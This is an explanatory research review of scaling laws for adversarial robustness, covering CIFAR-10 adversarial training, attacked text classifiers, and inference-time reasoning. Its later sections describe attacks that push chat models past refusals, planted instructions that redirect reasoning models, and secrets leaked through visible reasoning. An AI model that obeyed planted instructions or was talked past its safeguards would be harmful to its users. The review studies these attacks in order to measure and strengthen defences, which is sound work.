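Here the constants are A = 6.0, B = 7,000, E = 0.52, Q = 0.007, α = 0.24, β = 0.22, κ = 0.6 and ε = 0.04. Inside the square brackets, B/D shrinks as the dataset grows, but the other term depends only on image quality. With an FID of 1.76, the two terms are equal at about 1.1 billion images. Well beyond that number, more images of the same quality hardly reduce the loss.

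### A worked prediction

To convert losses to accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the runs on the best images:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

For a network of 316 million parameters trained on 500 million images with an FID of 1.65, the additive fit gives an E′ of 0.48 × 2.65^0.16, or 0.561, and a B′ of 9.89 × 2.65^(−0.28), or 7.53. The limited size of the network adds 6.69/(316 million)^0.24, or 0.061, to E′, and the limited data add 7.53/(500 million)^0.23, or 0.075. The total loss is therefore 0.697, which corresponds to an accuracy of 73.5% on the line. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

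| Parameters | Images | Training operations | Loss from size | Loss from data | Irreducible loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 500 million | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.5% |
| 3.16 billion | 5 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.561 | 77.7% |
| 31.6 billion | 50 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.561 | 80.2% |

The first hundredfold increase in compute adds about 4 points and the next adds 2.5. Scaling adds so little because most of the loss in the first row is already irreducible. Improving the images is more effective. If the 500 million images in the first row had an FID of 0, the formula would give 77.8%, the same gain as from 100 times the compute.

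The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. This is very close to the figure in the first row, but the two aren't quite comparable because the network had 94 layers and 366 million parameters, and its 500 million training examples included one real photograph for every seven generated ones. For a network of that size, the formula gives 73.6% under PGD, or about 72.6% under AutoAttack, so the network did about a point better than predicted. The real photographs may account for some of the difference, but probably not much. Wu, Song and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that replacing a tenth of the generated images with real ones added only 0.2 points, though they used a different kind of network. An error of one point is good for a forecast at five times the size of the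 largest dataset in the additive fit.

### Smaller networks and more images

The study's most useful result is a rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between network size and the number of images. Under the additive fit with good images, network size should grow as compute^0.48 and the number of images as compute^0.52, which is nearly the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues had found the same for language models. The previous record holder, trained by Wang, Pang and colleagues in 2023, had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. By all three fits, it was too large for its training budget.

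Bartoldson and colleagues tested the advice by using the same compute to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters, on more than three times as many images. It reached 71.59% and takes less than a third as much compute to run. Matching the old score took 20% less training compute. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7%.

It can even make sense to train a network smaller than the best size. According to the additive fit, a network half as large can reach the same loss if it trains on a little over twice as many images, which takes about 10% more compute in total. Someone who plans to use the network often would soon save that much compute by running the smaller one.

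These results support the formula where it matters in practice, but efficiency gains of this kind only move a network along the curve slightly faster. When network size and data grow in the best proportion, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks as compute^(−0.117). A tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of the gap, and halving the gap takes about 370 times the compute.

### The estimate of 10^30 operations

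In the same study, three people and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the attacked images that had fooled the best network, and the team used these labels to estimate average human accuracy at 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching this accuracy would take 10^30 operations even with an unlimited supply of perfect images, some 700 million times the compute used for their best network. The best way to divide that compute between network size and training data would be to train a network of about 2.8 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images, each 32 by 32 pixels.

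The printed constants don't quite support the estimate. With an FID of 0, they give 88.7% at 10^30 operations, and the curve flattens at 89.8%, just below the human figure, so it would never reach 90.46%. Near that limit, the compute required is extremely sensitive to the target accuracy. The same constants give about 10^28 operations for 88%, 10^31 for 89% and 10^35 for 89.5%. The estimate of 10^30 is best read as meaning that nobody will reach human accuracy by scaling up the 2024 methods, and a few factors of ten don't change that conclusion.

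### Where the 90% comes from

The additive and bottleneck fits give several values for the irreducible loss, each with its own ceiling:

| Fit | Image quality | Irreducible loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | FID 0 (hypothetical) | 0.48 | 89.8% |
| Bottleneck | FID 0 (hypothetical) | 0.52 | 86.8% |
| Bottleneck | FID 1.76 | 0.55 | 84.5% |
| Additive | FID 1.76 | 0.56 | 83.8% |

Only the first row is near 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues plotted that row beside the human result. For images of the quality they actually had, the irreducible loss in both fits corresponds to about 84%.

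The bottleneck fit implies a ceiling of about 79%, not 84%, because the quality term inside its square brackets remains no matter how many images are used. At an FID of 1.76, that term adds about 0.07 to the loss, which raises the formula's floor to about 0.62 or 0.63. The 2024 study's forecast for 10^25 operations, a loss of 0.63, is already roughly at this floor.

For the same images and the same 10^25 operations, the envelope fit predicts a loss of 0.50, or 88% accuracy, compared with 80% for the additive fit and 79% for the bottleneck fit. Under the other two formulas, no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 0.50. Bartoldson and colleagues write that the three fits point to similar conclusions, which is fair for the division of compute between model size and data but not for the ceiling. The additive and bottleneck formulas have a ceiling because they include a constant term,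 which the envelope formula omits. The runs stop too early to show which is right.

### How firmly the runs fix the floor

The additive fit's ceiling rises by about six points if image quality improves from what generators actually achieve to an FID of 0, but nobody has tested that step. The team estimated the effect of quality from image sets with FIDs between 1.65 and 6.79. The formula uses the logarithm of 1 + FID, and on that scale the step from 1.65 to 0 is about 90% as long as the whole tested range. FID is also an imperfect measure of how useful images are for training. It compares summary statistics, so a generator that copied its reference photographs would score 0 without supplying anything new to learn from.

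The straight-line fit from loss to accuracy is another weak point. It matches the data closely (R² = 0.98), but according to the additive fit, the runs behind it only cover losses from about 0.94 down to 0.73, or accuracies from 56% to 71%. Predicting accuracy at a loss of 0.48 extends the line past the data by more than the full range of losses it was fitted to. The relationship must also flatten at some point, because the line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34 and 126% at zero. If it begins to flatten before the loss falls to 0.48, the same irreducible loss corresponds to a ceiling below 90%.

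Leaving out some runs matters less. Bartoldson and colleagues excluded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million good images, which removed 12 of the 40 runs on their best set. These small networks had higher losses than the formula predicted. Including them changes E from 0.48 to 0.49 and lowers the ceiling from 89.8% to 89.0%.

The study gives no margin of error for any of its constants, so it is hard to know how much E could vary. A common way to estimate one is the bootstrap, which refits the formula many times, each time to a random sample of the runs drawn with repeats allowed. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses 200 such refits for each confidence interval. Mlodozeniec and Frei examined essentially the same fitting procedure that Bartoldson and colleagues used, and found very different curves that fit equally well.

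Refits of Hoffmann and colleagues' language-model data show roughly how much estimates of irreducible loss can vary. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found an irreducible loss of 1.817 in a reconstructed part of those data. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), using 217 of the training runs, found 1.893 when it fitted the logarithm of the loss and 1.905 when it fitted the loss itself. The highest and lowest estimates differ by about 5%, and a change of that size in E would move the CIFAR-10 ceiling by nearly two percentage points. The ceiling would still be near 90%, but any close match with the human score would be lost.

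Extrapolation adds further error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to small language models, then predicted the losses of models with up to 1,024 times the compute. The typical error, calculated from its published scores, was under 1% on the runs used for fitting and about 9% on the larger ones. Going from the best CIFAR-10 network to 10^30 operations is nearly three such jumps in a row. At a loss of 0.49, a 9% error corresponds to more than three points of accuracy.

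Some of the irreducible loss may come from the training method rather than the task. Bartoldson and colleagues applied their ten-step training attack to the horse image that AutoAttack had disguised, and got a picture that people could take for either a horse or a dog. In training, such a picture would keep the label "horse". If enough training images change in this way, the networks learn partly from bad labels, and removing those images might lower the irreducible loss. The team's evidence for this is preliminary.

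### Other networks and other recipes

All 233 runs used WideResNets, so the constants might apply only to that family. Wu and colleagues offer a partial check with vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and learn how each patch relates to the others. Researchers had thought these networks unsuitable for robust training on small datasets. With generated images and long training, the larger of two transformers reached 74.97% under AutoAttack. That is 1.3 points higher than Bartoldson and colleagues' best WideResNet, which had a comparable number of parameters and processed about as many images.

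The gains from scaling were also similar in size. This table compares them with the additive fit's predictions for the same changes to WideResNets.

| Change | Measured gain | Predicted for WideResNets |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times the parameters | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 times the training, smaller network | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 5 times the training, larger network | 2.8 points | 2.5 points |

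The comparison is loose because Wu and colleagues reused generated images during training and chose a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. It suggests that another architecture can gain a point or two without changing the slow rate of progress. Their best network reaches 75%, which is too far below every proposed ceiling, except perhaps the 79% from the bottleneck fit, to be much evidence of where accuracy levels off.

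A few months before the larger study, Debenedetti and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the benefit of extra compute. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the training loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and gave some networks a million generated images. They divided the range of compute into 19 bands, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and found that it grew as compute^0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. The additive fit predicts a gain of about 2.4 points for the same increase, starting from 73%.

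Data probably explain much of the difference. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million generated images, so longer runs mainly repeated images the network had already seen. In the later study, extra training always used new ones. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that generated data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters mattered most, and that runs with generated data gained more from scaling. Their curve doesn't help determine whether a ceiling exists, because it explains only 76% of the variation in the best scores, covers only two orders of magnitude of compute, and would pass 100% if extended far enough.

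A failed replication in the same study may be more important. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt a published training recipe from its description and code, and got 59.92% where the original had reported 63.58%. They checked the settings carefully but never found the cause. Unexplained details of training made a difference of 3.7 points, almost as much as the additive fit predicts from 100 times the compute. The two studies share an author, Bhavya Kailkhura, so they are not fully independent.

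*LipNeXt* (2026) describes a different method, which builds a limit on the Lipschitz constant into the network so that its robustness can be proved. Scaling these networks up with extra generated images kept raising clean accuracy but reduced the share of images for which robustness could be proved. Scaling laws for adversarial training therefore don't carry over to robust networks in general.

The laws also leave out compute spent after training. A WideResNet uses the same amount of compute on every image. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, a paper on language and vision models, argues that extra compute at inference can improve robustness even against attackers who have access to gradients. If that holds for small-image classifiers, it would get around a limit that applies only to training.

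### Curves that change direction

The additive formula assumes that each source of loss declines along a single power law forever. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible curve made of several power laws joined smoothly together. With one join, or "break", it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁ × f)

Here y is the error or loss and x is whatever grows, such as compute. The constant a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is its slope on a logarithmic plot before the break. The break comes at x = d, after which the slope is c₀ + c₁, and f controls how gradual the change is. Progress speeds up after the break if c₁ is positive, and slows down or reverses if it is negative.

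Caballero and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. Of the five formulas they compared, it gave the best predictions on 69% of image-classification tasks. A single power law plus a constant, the one-variable version of the formula behind the 90% ceiling, did best on 4%. These tests mostly concerned ordinary accuracy, but one example used published results for adversarially trained networks from an earlier study by Xie and Yuille. The curve correctly predicted the error of larger networks under a 20-step PGD attack, and the data they fitted lay around a break. One example with a handful of networks is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that robust accuracy follows a single power law.

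A break in a scaling curve is hard to predict from results that come before it. Caballero and colleagues trained networks to add four-digit numbers and found that progress suddenly became much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only with results from networks trained on at least 720 examples, well past the break. Similarly, runs that end near 10^21 operations cannot rule out a break at 10^24. If the exponent of the gap in the additive fit doubled there, each further tenfold increase in compute would remove 42% of the gap instead of 24%, and getting close to the floor would take far fewer than 10^30 operations. The estimated floor could also be wrong, because slow progress before a break can look like the approach to a limit.

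Other simple formulas have the opposite fault of predicting too much robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared pretrained image models and found that the attack success rate fell by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If extended, that line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and then turns negative. A straight line on a logarithmic scale puts no ceiling on robustness, for the same reason that the envelope fit doesn't. The study doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 results, because most of its attacks were random noise, masks and altered image styles, which are much easier to resist than an optimised attack.

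Much of the uncertainty about the 2024 law could be reduced with little effort. Bartoldson (2024) released the code for the training runs and for deriving the scaling laws under an open licence, so others could add confidence intervals, try curves with breaks and check the conversion to accuracy. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an independent refit of the CIFAR-10 law or repeated its training runs at a larger scale. In the closest work, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data from adversarial training using a method fixed in advance, but the data came from text classifiers.

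## Training experiments on language classifiers

The CIFAR-10 runs used networks of one family with at most a few hundred million parameters. Experiments on text classifiers cover much larger models, and the effect of size depends on whether the models are trained adversarially. Without adversarial training, larger language models are harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. Adversarial training makes models of every size far more robust, and larger models need fewer training examples but more compute to reach that robustness. These experiments show no ceiling, but nobody has fitted the results with a formula that could reveal one.

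### Models, tasks and attacks

Howe and colleagues used two families of language models. The Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ mainly in size. Qwen2.5 is a stronger and more recent family, trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. The team replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then trained each resulting classifier on 20,000 examples of a task. The Pythia classifiers have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers have 0.5 to 14 billion.

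The table lists the six tasks, with the lowest accuracy that the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers reached before any attack.

| Task | What the model decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | In which of two conversations an AI assistant is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
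| Harmless | In which of two conversations an AI assistant is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The attacks are automated searches for text to add to the input. The strongest uses the model's gradients, another uses only its outputs, and a baseline tries random tokens. Howe and colleagues chose the number of search steps separately for each task to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%. Success rates can therefore be compared across model sizes but not across tasks.

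### Size alone is an unreliable defence

The benefit of size depended on the task. The IMDB results alone would have suggested a strong scaling trend, since the gradient search fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every review and the largest on fewer than 20%. On Spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on WordLength size made no difference. The Qwen2.5 results were just as inconsistent, with some benefit from size on IMDB and Harmless, none on Spam and no clear trend on Helpful.

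*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in reward models, which score the quality of a chatbot's answers. It compared three models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none of which is known to have had adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert sentences succeeded more often on larger models. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these were strong models trained on 26 million comparisons between answers, and they were still vulnerable despite their size and plenty of ordinary training data.

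Howe and colleagues did find one case in which robustness improved steadily with size. When they attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests, the attacks overcame refusals less often in larger models. They attribute this to the safety training that the chat models had already received. Another possible reason is that the smallest model refused only 56% of the requests even before the attack, compared with 98% for the largest, so it was probably close to complying with many of the requests it did refuse.

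### What more search buys the attacker

The attacker's side is much more regular. Across models and tasks, attack success rose smoothly with the compute spent on the search. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a straight line between the logarithm of the compute and the logarithm of the odds of success, which is the same as

ρ / (1 − ρ) = c × κ^a

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the attacker's compute, and c and a are constants fitted for each model. Suppose a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. With 100 times the compute, the odds of success rise tenfold and the attack succeeds 9% of the time. Another factor of 100 raises the success rate to 50%, and a third raises it to 91%. When a is smaller, extra compute helps the attacker less.

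A search step takes more compute on a larger model, so the team expressed the attacker's compute as a share of the compute used to pretrain the model. For Pythia, a given number of steps is then the same share at every size. Larger Pythia models consistently took more steps to fool, while the Qwen2.5 models took about the same number whatever their size. In most combinations of model family, task and attack, extra compute also helped the attacker less against larger models (a was smaller). In some, such as those using random search on WordLength, it helped more.

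### Adversarial training on text

Howe and colleagues trained the models in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples and added the results to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some clean and some from the pool. They increased the gradient search from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 in the last, because a fixed attack soon stopped finding examples that fooled the model. The main tests used 128 steps, so this attack was stronger than any the models had trained on.

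On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or rose, whereas robust image classifiers normally lose clean accuracy. The form of the attack probably explains much of the difference. An image attacker can weaken the evidence for the correct label by altering every pixel value, but added text leaves the original message intact, so the model only has to learn to ignore the addition.

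Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that the total was higher. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it during training but did not extend it. Size therefore helps adversarial training mainly by letting the model learn from fewer examples.

### Attacks that differ from those in training

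Real attackers can choose methods that the trainer did not expect. Models trained against the gradient search also resisted the weaker search that uses only outputs, and this protection carried over about equally well at every size. Training against random text was much less useful. It reduced the gradient search's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped large models even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models were failing in simple ways that random text could correct.

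Changing the position of the added text had a greater effect. In training, the text always came at the end of the message. When the team placed it 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model size was reliably protected. The team ran this last test only once per model because it took so much compute, but the failure was consistent across sizes. A robustness score from these experiments therefore applies to additions near the end of a message, much as an image score applies to one perturbation budget.

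### Attack compute against defence compute

If the attacker and the defender both get more compute, either could gain the advantage. To examine this, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on one message against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training, for each Pythia model on Spam. Both axes are logarithmic, so the slope of a line shows roughly what percentage more compute the attacker needs when the defender uses 1% more.

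With a slope of 1, the attacker must double its compute each time the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model, which favours the attacker. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a defender that uses 100 times as much compute only increases the compute the attacker needs tenfold. If the attacker also uses 100 times as much, it has ten times what it needs, and its success rate rises above 2%. The slopes were even lower when the attacker put the text in a new position.

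Howe and colleagues still think that defenders could win in the long run, because they can also switch to a larger model. The lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so for the same defence compute, the attacker has to use more. If that continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it, even though the slope for each model stays below 1.

This is a reasonable reading of the plot, but it depends on extending a trend that the team did not fit with a formula. The plot also leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, which is far greater than the compute used for adversarial training. But the defender only has to train once, while the attacker has to spend compute on each message. Before adversarial training, an attack on Spam that used 0.0001% of the model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time. Adversarial training that used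 0.001% of pretraining compute reduced this to under 10%, so the training took about as much compute as attacking ten messages.

### How the cost of defence grows with model size

The public data from these experiments allow a more exact estimate of how the compute a defender needs changes with model size. Canale registered the method, the analysis code and the rule for interpreting the result before looking at any outcomes. The main analysis covers Spam and eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs for each. It measures the compute used, including the search for attacked examples, until attack success falls to 10% or less and remains there at the next test. Clean accuracy must also stay within two points of its starting value.

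All 16 runs reached the target, and the compute required grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78). The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so defending it takes about 340^0.60, or 33, times as much compute, with an interval of 12 to 95 times.

Pretraining compute for Pythia is proportional to N, so it rises by the full factor of 340. The share of pretraining compute that the defence requires therefore falls from roughly 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The absolute amount rises from about 4 × 10^16 operations to about 1.4 × 10^18. The number of training examples needed falls as N^(−0.42), to about a twelfth. These figures agree with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models learn from fewer examples but use more compute.

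Canale's exponent and the slopes in Howe and colleagues' plot are all below 1, but the slopes favor the attacker while the exponent favors the defender. The slopes show that, for a fixed model, the compute the attacker needs rises more slowly than the defender's. The exponent compares defense with pretraining, and it means that the defender's compute rises more slowly than pretraining compute as models get larger.

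The exponent is also some evidence that larger models favour defence. The test attack always used 128 search steps, and each step takes compute in proportion to the model's size. Attacking the largest model therefore took about 340 times as much compute as attacking the smallest, while defending the largest took only 33 times as much as defending the smallest. But attackers can use methods that need less compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found that when chat models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, gradient-based attacks needed about 20 times as much compute to reach a 50% success rate, but attacks built from ready-made templates needed only 2.8 times as much.

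The defence was also cheaper relative to pretraining on the other tasks.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Extra compute for a model 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 16 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 10 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 6 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 5 times |

Canale treats WordLength as undecided because its interval reaches 0.93 after a correction for running eight analyses. The Spam estimate changed little when the method was varied. The exponent was 0.58 with the target set at 5% and 0.47 with it set at 20%, and it ranged from 0.55 to 0.66 when one model size was left out at a time.

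The type of adversarial training mattered more than any of these choices. For models trained against random text, the gradient search's success rate never fell to the 10% target at any size on any of the four tasks, so no exponent could be fitted. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. The exponent of 0.60 therefore describes one defence against one kind of attack, and a different defence could scale better or fail altogether.

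### A training recipe that changes with size

The main weakness of the 0.60 estimate is that the models did not all receive the same training. To keep total compute similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest only 5. The training attack grew from 8 to 64 steps over each model's training, so after five rounds the smallest models faced attacks of about 13 steps, while the largest already faced 64. Small models may therefore have spent many rounds on attacks too weak to improve them much, which would exaggerate the compute they need and make the exponent too low.

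The bias would have to be large to change the conclusion. If the recipe had tripled the cost for the smallest model and left the largest unaffected, the true ratio would be about 100 rather than 33, and the exponent would be about 0.79. To hide an exponent of 1, the recipe would have to inflate the smallest model's cost roughly tenfold. Canale also fitted the four smallest sizes alone, since they all trained for 60 rounds. This gave an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, was too wide to settle the matter.

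Extending the result to much larger models is riskier. The largest model in the analysis has 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The fitted curve also bends slightly upward, which suggests that the required compute may grow faster at larger sizes, although the evidence for the bend is weak (p = 0.06). Canale proves that such a bend occurs when the total compute combines several power laws. If correcting one weakness takes compute in proportion to N^0.4 and correcting another takes it in proportion to N, the first may use most of the compute in small models and the second most of it in large ones. A fit to the small models would then underestimate the compute that large ones need.

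### More compute when answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Developers can also use extra compute to let these models write more for each answer, without changing their size or training.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of experiments, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate for a fixed amount of effort tended towards zero as the model spent longer reasoning. The same generally happened when the model answered questions from a web page that contained misleading instructions. The team had not adversarially trained the models for any of these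 tasks.

Forty human testers also needed more attempts to make o1-preview break a content rule at the highest reasoning setting (22.6 on average) than at the lowest (11.0). They needed about 16 at each of the three settings in between, so the gain was not smooth.

More reasoning didn't help when the rules were unclear. Attackers could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer plainly broke the model's policy, and they succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues also found that some attacks made o1-mini reason less, which left it easier to fool. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, however, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones, apparently because the model had become stuck in unproductive loops.

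The benefit extends beyond OpenAI's models. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models and varied their reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored instructions planted in its input about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. As in the OpenAI experiments, longer reasoning brought no clear gain on harmful requests.

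The result reverses if attackers can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever unsafe or secret text appeared in the intermediate steps. By that measure, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Each additional token is another chance for a mistake. If every token had a one in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, 100 tokens would reveal it about 1% of the time and 16,000 tokens about 80%. A password that appears in visible reasoning is a leak, but an attacker who wants to change the final answer gains little if the model repeats a planted instruction and then ignores it.

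Attacked images have been harder to handle. In the OpenAI experiments, a version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of a set of attacked photographs with little reasoning and 39% with the most. *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, which shares two authors with the CIFAR-10 scaling study, explains this by arguing that a model can reason its way past an attack only if it already perceives the attacked image reasonably well.

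Its experiments compared three related models on clean and attacked versions of 200 of these photographs. Step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of a model without adversarial training by 12.5 points on clean images but only 6.5 on attacked ones. A model with light adversarial training gained 9.5 points on both, and one with extensive adversarial training gained 10.5 points on clean images and 11 on attacked ones. The differences between models are uncertain with so few images, but a stronger attack that used the models' gradients produced the same pattern. Extra compute at answering time therefore seems to add to the benefit of adversarial training on images rather than replace it.

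### Why the text studies give no ceiling

The 90% ceiling for CIFAR-10 comes from the constant term in the image scaling law, and the formulas for text have no such term. In Howe and colleagues' formula, attack success approaches 100% as the attacker's compute grows and zero as it shrinks. This implies that enough searching will defeat the model on any message, but an attacker who can add only ten tokens has a finite number of options, and for some messages none of them may work. The formula cannot estimate how many such messages there are.

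Canale's power law estimates how much compute it takes to reach a chosen target. It gives a finite amount for every model size, so it assumes that the target can be reached. If robustness had a ceiling, some targets could not be met with any amount of training. The models trained against random text missed the target, but models of the same sizes met it after training against the gradient search, so the failure was due to the training method and not a general limit.

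The measured attack success rates show no sign of levelling off above 5%. On Spam, a model with 98% clean accuracy and a 5% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of about 93%. This is higher than the predicted ceiling for CIFAR-10, but the comparison means little because Spam has two possible answers instead of ten, and the attacker can add text but not alter the original message.

Attack success rates can also hide a limit on robust accuracy, because they exclude inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. No model reached 75% clean accuracy on Helpful and Harmless, so robust accuracy on those tasks would stay below 75% even if every attack failed. Some of the shortfall may come from the labels, since people can reasonably disagree about which of two replies is more helpful.

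The existing runs are poorly suited to estimating a ceiling for text, because the number of rounds and the strength of the training attack both change with model size. An estimate would need runs more like those on CIFAR-10, which keep the training recipe the same at every size and vary model size and the number of attacked examples separately. Researchers could then fit the loss under attack with a formula that includes a constant term.

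## Comparisons of published image models

The scaling experiments on small images and on text used models trained for the purpose. Comparing published models from different teams gives less control but covers a much wider range, including full-size photographs and models with billions of parameters. On CIFAR-10, the record for robust accuracy has recently risen about as fast as the 2024 scaling law implies. On ImageNet, adversarial training with about a billion images has set a record by a wide margin. Neither result shows where robust accuracy would level off.

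Such comparisons are limited because size, data, training recipe and year all change together. The recipe alone can matter most. RobustBench lists many networks with the same design, WideResNet-34-10 (34 layers, each ten times the basic width), and their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 range from 0.3% to 62.8%.

### The CIFAR-10 record

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to both old and new networks, so its scores from different years are comparable. The table shows the main improvements in the record. It uses the leaderboard's "best known" figures, which replace the AutoAttack score if an outside attack has produced a lower one.

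| Date | Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| March 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 71.1% |
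| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Most of the early rise came from better training and more data. By 2022, the WideResNet-34-10 design had reached 58.0% with no added images, 14 points above the 2018 score. The design that set the October 2020 record scored 57.1% when trained without added images, nearly nine points below the record. Larger networks helped too, but they cannot explain most of a 22-point gain in under three years.

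The last row is Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. It still ranked first on the leaderboard in April 2026, and Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard had no model newer than 2024. The best published result, 74.97% under AutoAttack, comes from Wu and colleagues' larger vision transformer, which was presented at the AAAI conference in 2025 but is not on the leaderboard. The lack of new entries is therefore poor evidence that robustness has stopped improving. Much current research also doesn't try to set a record. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for instance, compares training methods on small networks, where established methods score around 50%.

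The transformer's score is probably close to its true robustness, since the model was trained with ordinary adversarial training. Later attacks have not lowered the leaderboard's AutoAttack figures for single networks trained this way by much more than 0.1 points.

Much of the transformers' late success comes from their training data. The best transformer on the leaderboard, from 2022, scores 57.6%. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer reached 56.9% under PGD attack when trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and 73.8% when generated images made up 90% of its training data.

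### The record against the scaling law

The leaderboard also allows a rough test of the scaling law on networks that other teams trained. Two papers from 2021, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, each trained networks of several sizes on one collection of generated images. The table compares their gains with those predicted by the additive fit, the formula behind the 90% ceiling. The last row compares the first of the two 2023 records with the 2024 record, which used a network 1.4 times as large and about five times as many training examples.

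| Change | Measured gain | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 36 million parameters, 100 million images | 4.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 11 to 36 million parameters, 1 million images | 4.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 36 to 267 million parameters, 100 million images | 2.7 points | 2.9 points |
| 36 to 267 million parameters, 1 million images | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 267 to 410 million parameters, 1 million images | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
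| 2023 record to 2024 record | 3.0 points | 2.8 points |

The formula works well except on the smallest networks, which belong to a different family and gain more from extra size than it predicts. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that their small networks did worse than the formula predicted. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because the same team fitted the formula and trained the 2024 network.

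According to the same formula, the next three points would take about 20 times the compute of the 2024 record, whereas the last three took about seven times the compute of the 2023 record. That may be one reason nobody has simply trained a larger WideResNet. But all these networks score below 75%, so their agreement with the formula does not show whether the curve flattens at 84% or 90%, or keeps rising.

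### Size and data in 36 pretrained models

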